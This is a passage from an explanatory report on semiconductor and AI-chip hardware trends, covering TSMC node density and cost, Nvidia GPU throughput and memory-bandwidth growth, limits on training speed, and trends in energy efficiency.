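Foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, publish better figures. They usually quote each node's gains in density, speed at equal power and power at equal speed. Most figures below come from TSMC's current technology page, but those for N3E come from another TSMC page, and those for N2U and A13 come from its 2026 announcement. The "A" in newer names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. The last column shows the density gain the names would imply if they were lengths.

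| Comparison | Production | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density | Implied by names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 over N16 | 2018 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× (logic) | 5.2× |
| N3E over N5 | 2023 | about +20% | over −30% | about 1.6× (logic) | 2.8× |
| N2P over N3E | 2026 | +18% | −36% | 1.2× (logic), 1.15× (chip) | 2.3× |
| A16 over N2P | 2026 | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.1× (chip) | 1.6× |
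| N2U over N2P | 2028 | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03× (logic) | 1× |
| A14 over N2 | 2028 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× (logic) | 2.0× |
| A13 over A14 | 2029 | no figure | no figure | 1.06× (from 6% less area) | 1.2× |

The speed and power columns are alternatives. A designer who moves from N3E to N2P can run the same circuit 18% faster on the same power, run it at the old speed on 36% less power, or choose something in between. Keeping the old speed multiplies operations per joule by 1.56 (1 / 0.64). Multiplying that by the 1.18 speed gain would count the same improvement twice. For AI, where work divides easily among many circuits, the power saving is usually more useful than the extra speed.

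These are a manufacturer's figures for its own products, and "up to" usually marks the top of a range. Elsewhere, TSMC gives A14's gains as 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power. Gains also depend on the circuit. A16's density gain comes from a test on an Arm processor core (VLSI Symposium, 2026), and an AI chip with a different mix of circuits could gain more or less.

Even at face value, the density gains are small. The combined gains from N5, which entered production in 2020, through N3E and N2 to A14 in 2028 increase logic density by a factor of about 2.3, equivalent to doubling every six or seven years.

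Transistor density on Nvidia's chips has risen somewhat more than TSMC's figures alone would predict. From the B200 to Rubin, it rose by a factor of 1.62, close to the expected gain in logic density from N5 to N3P (about 1.66). But from the H100 to the B200 it rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, depending on the exact die area, although both chips used versions of the same process. Denser layouts, a new mix of circuits or a change in how Nvidia counts transistors may explain the difference. This gain is a residual, like the one Moore attributed to cleverness, and it may not recur every generation.

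### Memory shrinks more slowly than logic

The table distinguishes logic density from chip density because the parts of a chip shrink at different rates. Besides logic, a die contains analogue circuits and SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory that keeps data close to the arithmetic units. An SRAM cell typically uses six transistors to store one bit. Small random differences between these transistors can make the cell lose its bit, and such differences matter more as transistors shrink. Designers also packed the cell as tightly as they could long ago. Better layouts can still save space in logic, but SRAM, like Moore's CCD memory, has little left to gain from them.

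AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* reports that TSMC's chip density figures are for a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. It lists N3E's chip density as 1.3 times that of N5, and its logic density as 1.6 times. For both figures to hold, the half of the chip that isn't logic must have become at most 1.1 times as dense. This is consistent with TSMC's smallest reported SRAM cell, which was 0.021 square micrometres on both nodes. If a designer moved an unchanged N5 chip with that mix to N3E, logic would shrink from half of the die to about two-fifths.

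The gap is narrower at N2P, mainly because logic density increased only 1.2-fold. Chip density is the safer figure for forecasting a whole die. It increases only about 1.8-fold in the eight years from N5 to A14.

Slow SRAM scaling gives designers another reason to split a chip into several dies. They can use a new node only for the parts that benefit from it and make the rest on an older, cheaper one. AMD, for example, keeps its input/output circuits on older nodes, according to the Stanford review.

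For the next few years, most of the growth in transistors per package would have to come from more dies. Moving from N3P, the process used for Rubin, to A16 should raise chip density by a factor of about 1.2. A package with ten reticle-sized dies at that density would hold around 2 trillion transistors, six times as many as Rubin. The extra dies would account for a factor of five.

### How small transistors can get

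Estimates of the minimum transistor size vary. Constantin's Asterisk article *The Transistor Cliff* cites a 2015 paper that puts the shortest workable silicon gate at 4 to 5 nm. Below that length, switching a transistor would take so little energy that random heat could turn it on and off. Constantin expected the industry to reach this limit by about 2030. Other materials could allow shorter gates, and a team at Tsinghua University has reported a transistor with a 0.34 nm gate made from graphene and molybdenum disulfide. However, this was a single laboratory device, and an AI chip needs hundreds of billions of transistors.

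Lithography may become an obstacle sooner, because light can't print features much smaller than its wavelength. Constantin reports that Paolo Gargini, who chaired the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), predicted that lithography would reach its limits around 2029.

The roadmap's 2022 edition projects that transistor dimensions will level off gradually. Gate length settles at about 12 nm from 2028, well above the thermodynamic limit, and the distance between gates falls only from 48 nm in 2022 to 38 nm by the mid-2030s. Most of the later gains in density come from stacking transistors in layers. TSMC's modest steps for 2028 and 2029 are consistent with this slowdown. Over the next decade, the diminishing gain from each node may therefore matter more than a hard size limit of the kind that Epoch AI's 2022 model of GPU performance assumes.

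Stacking raises density without shrinking transistors, so it avoids the size limit. Manufacturers can stack finished dies or build one layer of transistors on top of another within a die, which Constantin writes could double density. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029. Together, its announced nodes and two-layer stacks would raise density roughly threefold over N3E. Constantin's overall estimate, that three-dimensional designs and advanced packaging would raise density at least tenfold by 2030, therefore now looks much too high for logic.

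The main difficulty with stacking is heat. In 1965 Moore argued that integrated circuits would not overheat because they are flat, so every source of heat is close to a cooling surface. In a stack, the lower or middle layers no longer have that surface nearby. Two layers of logic running at full speed also produce twice as much heat per unit of chip area as one, which makes the power limit more severe. Memory produces less heat than logic, and Rubin's memory stacks already have 12 layers.

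### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Moore's 1965 claim depended on components getting cheaper, and some writers argue that by this standard Moore's law ended long ago. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If the share of working chips stays the same, a new node therefore makes transistors cheaper only when density rises faster than wafer cost. A14's chip density is about 20% higher than N2's, so its transistors are cheaper only if an A14 wafer costs less than about 20% more than an N2 wafer.

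Constantin writes that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has since risen to $2.16 at 3 nm, as high as it was around 2005. Constantin credits the figures to the consultancy International Business Strategies but doesn't give their unit. The price is presumably for a large batch of transistors, since Rubin would cost more than $700 billion if each transistor cost $2.16.

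The Stanford review dates the change to about the same time but describes a levelling off instead of a rise. Its chart, adapted from a 2019 presentation by Qualcomm's chief executive, ends in 2016, so it doesn't show what happened at 7 nm and below.

Khan and Mann's CSET report reached a more optimistic conclusion for those years. It estimated that the price a foundry would charge for the same number of transistors fell from $331 at 16 nm to $233 at 7 nm, then rose slightly to $238 at 5 nm. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that A14 should bring a significant improvement in cost over its 2 nm technology, but it gave no figure and has an incentive to be optimistic about a future product.

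The estimates agree that the rapid fall in cost per transistor is over. The evidence that transistors have become more expensive is much weaker, because it comes from a series without a stated unit and conflicts with the CSET estimates. A reasonable forecast would keep the cost per transistor roughly flat and allow for slow movement in either direction. The Stanford review notes that joining dies raises the cost per transistor, because the manufacturer also has to make the base that connects them.

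### When twice the transistors don't give twice the performance

Doubling the transistor count doubles performance only if the designer adds more of everything the program uses. From the V100 to the A100, the count rose 2.57 times. Peak FP16 throughput on the tensor cores rose almost as much, from 125 to 312 trillion FLOP/s. But FP32 throughput outside the tensor cores rose only 1.24 times, from 15.7 to 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, so a scientific simulation running in FP32 got no extra arithmetic from most of the new transistors.

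Power can also limit growth in transistor counts. Even with the 36% power saving that TSMC promises for N2P over N3E, twice as many transistors at the same speed would need 28% more power. Nvidia raised the power limit from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,000 watts for the B200, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

Performance can also rise much faster than transistor count. Rubin has 1.62 times as many transistors as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports a peak throughput of 50 petaflop/s for Rubin in Nvidia's 4-bit format, compared with 10 for Blackwell. Part of the gain comes from redesigned tensor cores, which do twice as much work per cycle.

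Many users won't see that fivefold gain. When a language model writes its answer, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so Nvidia describes this phase as limited by the memory system. Rubin has 2.8 times Blackwell's memory bandwidth, so its speed at this task should rise by a factor closer to 2.8 than to 5, unless software makes better use of the memory. A forecaster could not have derived either number from the transistor count.

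## Speed: clock rate, throughput and delivered performance

The speed of a chip can mean at least four things, and they have grown at very different rates.

| Meaning | What it measures | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | Cycles per second | Nearly flat in CPUs since the early 2000s |
| Sequential speed | How soon one task finishes when its steps must run in order | Rising, but much more slowly than before 2003 |
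| Peak throughput | Operations per second with every arithmetic unit busy | Doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years in AI chips, depending on what is counted |
| Delivered throughput | Operations per second on a real workload | Follows arithmetic for some workloads and slower-growing memory bandwidth for others |

### Clock frequency and sequential tasks

In conference slides, Thompson (2020) traces CPU clock rates from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, a rise of about 33% a year. At that rate, a chip would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018. The actual 2018 chip in the slides had six cores at 4 GHz, so clock rates had risen by less than 2% a year since 2002. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the slowdown mainly to power.

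Sequential speed depends on clock rate and on how much work the chip does per cycle, so it kept growing after clock rates stalled. Most of the evidence comes from SPECint scores. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004) found that these scores rose by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 1996 and by 41% a year from 1996 to 2004. In the later period, clock rate rose by about 29% a year. Faster transistors provided 20% a year, and designers got the rest by dividing instructions into shorter steps. That leaves about 9% a year (1.41 / 1.29) for everything else, such as larger caches and more instructions per cycle. A forecaster who split the trend this way in 2004 and expected the clock to stall would have predicted growth of about 9% a year.

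That forecast would have been roughly right, though the estimates vary. Thompson gives growth rates of 52% a year for 1994–2003, 23% for 2003–2011, 12% for 2011–2015 and 4% for 2015–2018. Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a separate line to each version of the benchmark and finds that growth slowed less sharply, from 26.2% a year for the 1992 version to 13.9% for the 2007 version and 10.5% for the 2017 version. It attributes the gains since 2007 to faster memory, larger caches and, for some programs, additional cores.

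Some of these scores overstate sequential speed. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook notes that the fastest results since 2007 come from software that automatically spreads the work over several cores. Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) cites two lower estimates. Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted growth of 19% a year, put the actual figure closer to 5%, and a chart from AMD showed that single-core performance had begun to fall. Preshing thought both were a little low. Growth slowed sharply in all the estimates. At 52% a year, a sequential task would run 66 times as fast after ten years, compared with 2.6 times as fast at 10% a year.

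### Peak throughput of Nvidia's data-centre chips

Neural networks need mostly parallel arithmetic, so AI chips can keep improving by doing more operations in each cycle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Emanuele Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, gives the most detailed measurements of this progress, using specifications for 102 GPUs from the Tesla C870 (2007) to the B300 (2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each property over time, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. A slope of β per year gives a doubling time of ln 2 / β. For FP16 throughput, β is about 0.48 and the doubling time is 1.43 years.

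They ran the same analysis on a smaller set containing only the top-performing GPU of each year:

| Property | All 102 GPUs: growth per year (doubling time) | Top GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 throughput | 62.3% (1.43 years) | 68.7% (1.32 years) |
| FP32 throughput | 51.4% (1.67 years) | about 58% (1.5 years) |
| Memory size | 23.4% (3.29 years) | 29.8% (2.66 years) |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% (3.41 years) | 29.6% (2.68 years) |
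| Release price | 14.8% (5.03 years) | 22.7% (3.39 years) |
| Thermal design power | 4.6% (15 years) | 8.6% (8.45 years) |

The price trend is the least certain, because the researchers could not find reliable prices for about a third of the GPUs.

The FP16 and FP32 throughput trends partly reflect changes in number format and type of arithmetic unit, so they don't show how fast throughput would have grown with both held fixed. For each format, the researchers used the highest figure that a chip offers, so the trend jumps when Nvidia adds tensor cores for that format (2017 for FP16 and 2020 for FP32). Chips made before 2016 had no FP16 hardware, so the researchers used their FP32 throughput instead. The FP32 figures for newer chips are for TF32, a 19-bit format.

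Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two types of unit belong in one trend because they compete for space on the chip. The effect is visible in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations use. Among the top-performing GPUs, FP64 throughput peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, while FP16 throughput kept rising. A laboratory that replaced its H100s with newer Nvidia chips could therefore lose peak FP64 throughput.

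All these figures assume the boost clock, a frequency a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot, so they overstate sustained performance. The growth rates are still accurate if the overstatement is about the same in each generation, but the specifications don't show whether it is.

### Why Epoch AI finds a slower doubling

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips used in notable machine-learning experiments from 2010 to 2023. It finds that FP32 throughput, excluding tensor cores, doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. Epoch AI had tensor-core figures for only seven or eight chips in each floating-point format, so it reported their gain separately instead of fitting a trend. On average, a chip's tensor cores did about eight times as many FP16 operations per second as its ordinary units did in FP32. Rahman's *The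 computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) uses a database of over 170 chips and finds the same doubling time for FP16, again treating tensor cores as an additional gain.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's data include many less common chips, which count as much towards the trend as the chips most AI developers use, and Epoch AI analyses tensor cores separately. A rough calculation suggests that the tensor cores matter more. From 2007 to 2025, doubling every 2.3 years gives a factor of about 230. Multiplying this by 8, the average gain from tensor cores, gives about 1,800, and multiplying it by 15, the H100's gain, gives about 3,400. Doubling every 1.43 years gives about 6,200. The one-off gain from tensor cores therefore accounts for most of the difference, and the choice of chips could account for the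 rest.

The 1.43-year figure describes how fast the arithmetic available for AI grew on Nvidia's data-centre chips, including the switch to tensor cores. The 2.3-year figure describes how fast one kind of arithmetic improved across AI chips in general. A forecaster who extends the faster trend assumes that Nvidia will keep finding redesigns as valuable as tensor cores, while one who extends the slower trend assumes that it won't find any.

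Growth across recent chips falls between the two rates if the format stays at FP16. Nvidia lists 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 for Rubin, about four times the H100's 989 trillion, a doubling every two years from 2022 to 2026. But FP8 throughput rose from about 2,000 trillion to 17,500 trillion, a doubling every 1.3 years. Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, although halving the bits usually only doubles throughput. Before choosing a growth rate, a forecaster therefore has to predict which format developers will use.

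Headline figures can also mislead by assuming sparsity. Nvidia labels Rubin's 50 petaflop/s in its 4-bit format a "sparse specification", which relies on the chip skipping some of the zeros in the data. The dense figure, which counts every operation, is 35 petaflop/s. Blackwell's comparable figure is 10, so the gain is 3.5-fold, not the fivefold that the headline suggests. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, combines gains from sparsity and lower precision. Its claimed 1,000-fold gain from 2016 to 2024, which implies a doubling every 0.8 years, compares FP16 on the older chip with sparse FP4 on the newer one. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject it as a basis for forecasts because the number of bits per value can't keep falling.

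### How much the clock contributed

In 2019 Sun and colleagues called rising clock frequency the most important factor in GPU performance gains, a conclusion that now looks surprising. GPU clocks had tripled from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. The biggest jump came in 2016, when Nvidia went from 1,216 MHz in its GTX 980 to 1,733 MHz in its GTX 1080. GPU clocks could keep rising after CPU clocks had stalled because GPUs started from a much lower frequency.

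A threefold rise in clock rate explains only part of the growth in throughput. Epoch AI used a dataset based on Sun and colleagues' and found that the FP32 throughput of GPUs in general also doubled every 2.3 years, which is a factor of about 37 from 2007 to 2019. If the clock contributed a factor of three, the remaining factor of about 12 came from more arithmetic units and more work per unit in each cycle.

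Sun and colleagues compared clock rate with die size and thermal design power. The power of the largest GPUs had only doubled, from about 150 to 300 watts, so clock rate was the fastest-growing of the three. They did not compare it with the number of arithmetic units. Their data came mostly from consumer GPUs, and their throughput figures left out tensor cores.

That result is therefore compatible with the later emphasis on core counts. Clock rate has mattered less since then. The H100 of 2022 has a maximum clock of 1.98 GHz, only 14% above that of the GTX 1080 of 2016, and its tensor cores have a maximum of 1.83 GHz. A forecaster who extended the tripling would have made the same mistake as someone who extended the CPU trend in 2002.

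### Memory bandwidth and the roofline

The roofline model expresses in one line how memory bandwidth limits throughput:

attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Attainable throughput rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. To reach that peak, a program needs at least as many operations per byte as the chip's peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth.

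Nvidia's current specifications give Rubin a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. An earlier figure, which Glenn K. Lockwood lists, was 22, so the improvement over Blackwell is about 2.4-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The lower figure gives these requirements:

| Format | Peak dense throughput (FLOP/s) | FLOP per byte to stay busy | Answers to write at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4,000 trillion | 208 | 208 |
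| FP8 | 17,500 trillion | 911 | 456 |
| FP4 | 35,000 trillion | 1,823 | 456 |

The last column applies the model to a chatbot. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write each token of a single answer, the chip rereads the weights and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. An FP8 weight takes up one byte, so the chip does 2 FLOP per byte it reads. Rubin could then do at most 38 trillion FLOP/s (2 × 19.2 trillion), or 0.2% of its peak. If the chip writes many answers at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. It needs about 456 simultaneous answers to reach its peak in FP8. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation, which it can't share between answers.

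Batching raises total throughput, but it doesn't help one user get an answer sooner. A model with 100 billion FP8 weights takes up 100 gigabytes. Rubin can read those weights at most 192 times per second, so a single chip that writes one token at a time can't give any user more than 192 tokens per second. For a given model on one chip, this limit depends on memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic units wouldn't raise it.

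Training does much more arithmetic per byte because it processes many tokens together. Multiplying two square FP8 matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOP, and the chip has to move at least 3n² bytes, so it does at most 2n/3 FLOP per byte. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that the H100 needs matrices with about 896 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy. The same calculation gives about 1,370 for Rubin. Large language models typically have matrices around 10,000 numbers wide, so a single chip can usually meet this requirement, but doing so gets harder when developers divide each matrix among many chips.

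Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 throughput grew 32.5% a year faster than memory bandwidth, a gap known as the memory wall. Rubin narrows this gap in FP16, where it must perform 208 FLOP per byte to reach peak throughput, compared with 295 for the H100. In FP8, the requirement rises from about 600 on the H100 to 911 on Rubin. FP8 workloads that were already limited by memory bandwidth will therefore gain less from Rubin than its peak throughput suggests.

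Utilisation depends on these limits as well as on software and communication between chips. Epoch AI cites utilisation of 5–20% for common supercomputing workloads and 20–70% for training machine-learning models. Raising utilisation from 20% to 70% would multiply delivered throughput by 3.5 without new chips, but utilisation can't exceed 100%, so such gains can't continue for long.

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim recommends basing trends on benchmarks of real workloads instead of peak figures. That is difficult over long periods, and Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak figures partly because no benchmark covers GPUs from the whole 2007–2025 period. The long-run trend in delivered throughput is therefore much less certain than the trend in peak throughput.

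### Why more chips may not finish a training run sooner

Amdahl's law applies to extra chips as well as to extra cores. If a share s of the work has to run in order and n chips divide the rest equally, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

With s at 1%, a hundred chips make the task only about 50 times as fast.

Training a neural network is sequential in two ways. Training steps must run in order, because each step processes a batch of tokens and then adjusts the weights that the next step uses. Within a step, the model's layers must also run in order, because each layer uses the output of the one before. Chips can divide up the tokens in a batch and the arithmetic within a layer, but each layer still takes some minimum time, or latency, because starting a calculation and sending data between chips cause delays.

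Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the largest training run that could finish in three months with unlimited chips. They assume a model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, and a latency of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication. About half of that latency is the shortest time they measured for a multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for network delay.

- Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. A step therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
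- About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months, enough to process 8.7 × 10^15 tokens.
- A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model, mainly its weights). The model can then have about 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
- Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish in time however many chips the developer bought. Utilisation starts to fall at much smaller run sizes. For H100s in servers of eight, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that it falls noticeably above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because the chips can't exchange data fast enough. Extra chips still help at that point, but doubling their number typically multiplies total throughput by only about 1.6. At the latency limit, doubling the number of chips adds no throughput and halves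 utilisation.

Current training runs are far from the latency limit. Nvidia's projections for Rubin use the example of a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. With the same batch size, latency and number of layers, the run would need 25 million steps, which would take at least about 25 hours. Cost is also likely to limit training runs before latency does, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

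The limit on data exchange is closer, but better connections can raise it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if all the H100s were connected at the speed of Nvidia's fastest links, utilisation would begin to fall at 4 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Nvidia's Rubin system partly does this by joining 72 GPUs with such links, compared with eight in the H100 servers.

The batch size is the most important uncertainty. Doubling it halves the number of steps for a given amount of data. Larger models also need more data, so doubling the batch size quadruples the largest possible run. But beyond a critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch improves each step less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical size grows with the one-sixth power of training compute. When they use a more optimistic estimate, in which it grows roughly with the cube root, utilisation falls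 at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Later evidence for training on fresh data is fairly encouraging. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier estimate of 0.47 for the exponent. If tokens grow with the square root of compute, as they do under the 20-token rule, the critical batch size grows as about the 0.24 power of compute. This rate is between the two assumptions and would put the limits above the original estimates. But the 0.47 figure comes from a model with only 302 million parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) offers a formula for improving such estimates, with separate terms for the number of steps and the batch size. Researchers can fit it with fewer training runs because it also uses runs with non-ideal batch sizes.

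A training run can take longer even when throughput rises. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes software for training robot-control models, reports a test with a fixed number of examples per GPU. Adding GPUs across several servers raised the number of examples processed per second almost in proportion. But communication between the servers lengthened each step from 0.735 to 0.93 seconds, so a run with a fixed number of steps would have taken 27% longer on the larger system. The extra GPUs save time only if the larger batch allows the developer to use fewer steps.

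That condition may fail when developers run out of new text and train repeatedly on the same data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, finds that smaller batches then work better. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch was about 260,000 tokens, while two formulas for training on fresh data gave batches 2.9 and 4.7 times as large. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens gives a run of 340 million steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s at 2.1 seconds per step. In a simulation, dividing the model among eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times as fast, and further division didn't help, so the run would still take about six years.

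Min calls the 70-billion-parameter case illustrative because the model is so much larger than those in the experiments. Small batches also did better in the measured results for the smaller model, given enough time. A large batch on 64 GPUs gave the best result when there was time for only 8,000 steps, but with time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 GPUs produced a better model than a large batch on 64.

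## Energy efficiency: operations per joule

A chip's energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, determines how much arithmetic its owner can run with a given amount of power and cooling. The figure depends on how much of the surrounding equipment an analyst includes and how busy the chip is.

### Chips, servers and whole sites

Chip efficiency is peak throughput divided by thermal design power, which covers only the chip. A data centre also uses power for CPUs, storage, links between chips, switches and cooling, and loses some in its power supply. Epoch AI estimated these overheads for a data centre at full load, mostly from Nvidia's reference designs for its GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips. The table applies these estimates to a B200 that does three times as many operations per joule as an A100.

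| Power included | Multiple of the previous row | FP16 operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | | 2.3 trillion |
| Whole servers | 1.53 | 1.5 trillion |
| All computing equipment, including switches between servers | 1.14 | 1.3 trillion |
| Whole site, including cooling, lighting and power losses | 1.40 | 1.0 trillion |

The GPUs use only 41% of the site's power, so a forecaster who applies chip efficiency to the site's total power will overestimate its throughput by a factor of 2.4.

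Reducing the overheads can't keep raising efficiency indefinitely. The last multiple, 1.40, is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Perfect cooling and power delivery would lower it to 1, a one-off efficiency gain of 40%. If the overheads stay constant, site efficiency grows at the same rate as chip efficiency.

Efficiency in use is the number of operations a chip performs per joule it consumes. A chip that reaches 40% of its peak throughput while drawing its full rated power achieves 40% of its data-sheet efficiency. Rated power is a rough proxy for actual draw. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites a textbook estimate that rated power is about two-thirds of the maximum draw.

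The efficiency of ordinary computers has improved faster in typical use than at peak load. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD wrote in Electronic Design that most computers run at their peak only 1–2% of the time. From 2009 to 2016, the efficiency of servers at peak load doubled every 2.9 years. In typical use, which they represented by power consumption at 10% load, it doubled every 1.7 years because manufacturers cut the power that idle parts waste. The faster gains can't continue indefinitely because idle power can't fall below zero.

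### Koomey's law

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) tracks the energy efficiency of computers from ENIAC, announced in 1946, to the machines of 2009. It combines performance data, mostly from the economist William Nordhaus, with measurements of each computer's power at full load. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law.

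The trend began well before microchips. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum tube era, because smaller tubes with lower capacitance and current were faster and more efficient. Transistors then replaced tubes, and from 1959 to 1961 the most efficient computers were about 100 times as efficient as the least efficient. The long-run rate therefore includes a large, one-time gain from the switch to transistors.

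Koomey (2010) gives the fit an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean that every computer lay on the line. But the line covers roughly a trillionfold improvement, so even a marked slowdown in the last few years would hardly affect the fit. Koomey later examined the years after 2000 separately and found a doubling time of 2.6 years in the same data. New data from AMD for 2008–2016 followed almost exactly the same slower trend. Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling.

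The 2011 paper predicted that the historical pace would continue. Doubling every 1.57 years would have produced a 310-fold gain from 2009 to 2022, compared with 32-fold at the slower rate. The forecast would have been about ten times too high, although the slowdown was already present in the data behind it.

Supercomputer efficiency has improved slightly faster than the revised trend. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. The study covered 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500 ranking, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Performance doubled every 1.85 years, so if both trends describe the same machines, their power consumption roughly tripled over the period.

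### The trend for AI chips

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) had doubled every two years. The most efficient chips in FP16 were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, and the H100, at 1.4 trillion. In November 2026 Epoch AI still gave a rate of roughly 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since growth of 40% a year means doubling every 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year.

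The MIT study of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs reports a faster rate. For the top GPU of each year, FP16 throughput per watt grew by 55.4% a year. This is a doubling every 1.57 years, which happens to match Koomey's original figure. Throughput grew by 68.7% a year and power by 8.6% (1.687 / 1.086 ≈ 1.554). Efficiency grew at almost the same rate across all 102 GPUs, because both throughput and power grew more slowly than for the top GPUs.

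Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate probably differs from Epoch AI's for the same reasons as in throughput growth. They cover only Nvidia's data-centre chips and include tensor cores in the trend. From 2007 to 2025, growth of 55.4% a year produces a total gain 6.5 times as large as Epoch AI's 40% a year would. The average eightfold gain from tensor cores could explain the whole difference if Epoch AI's efficiency trend excludes that gain, as its throughput trend does.

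Neither trend includes Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives its power rating as 2,300 watts, up from 1,800, after Nvidia reportedly raised the chip's clock and memory speeds. The table combines that rating with Nvidia's listed dense throughput. The last column compares the chips using each one's shortest floating-point format, because the H100 has no FP4 arithmetic.

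| | FP16 operations per joule | FP8 operations per joule | Shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.41 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion (FP8) |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.74 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 15.2 trillion (FP4) |
| Growth per year | 5% | 28% | 52% |

Rubin's efficiency matches the 40% trend only if developers switch to a shorter number format. In FP16, Rubin appears to be less efficient than the B200, which does about 2.3 trillion operations per joule. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin's FP16 throughput is only about 1.6 times that of the chips in GB200 systems. Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats shorter than 4 bits, so future gains will have to come from something other than shorter formats.

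These figures are uncertain because the GPUs may draw less than their rated power. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which allows 2,500 watts per GPU. If each GPU drew its rated 2,300 watts, only 200 would remain for its share of the servers, network and cooling, far less than Epoch AI estimates. Either the 100 megawatts leave out some equipment or the GPUs run below their rating. If they run below it, they could use a lower voltage and perform more operations per joule than the table shows.

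Efficiency in use can improve faster than any of these peak figures. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early Rubin systems running the language model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 systems. Peak FP4 efficiency rose less than twofold, since Rubin does 3.5 times as many operations per second on roughly twice the power. Faster memory probably explains part of the difference. The 5.4-fold gain comes from a single model on engineering samples, so it doesn't establish a trend.

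### Where the energy goes

A chip uses energy to do arithmetic, move data and fetch instructions. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compiles approximate energy figures for modern chips. The table converts them to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit number.

| Step | Energy per bit | Energy per 16-bit number | Equivalent FP16 operations |
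|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Sending data across a chip | 0.6 pJ | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
| Reading data from main memory | about 5 pJ | 80 pJ | 530 |
| Sending data off the chip | 1–10 pJ | 16–160 pJ | 110–1,070 |

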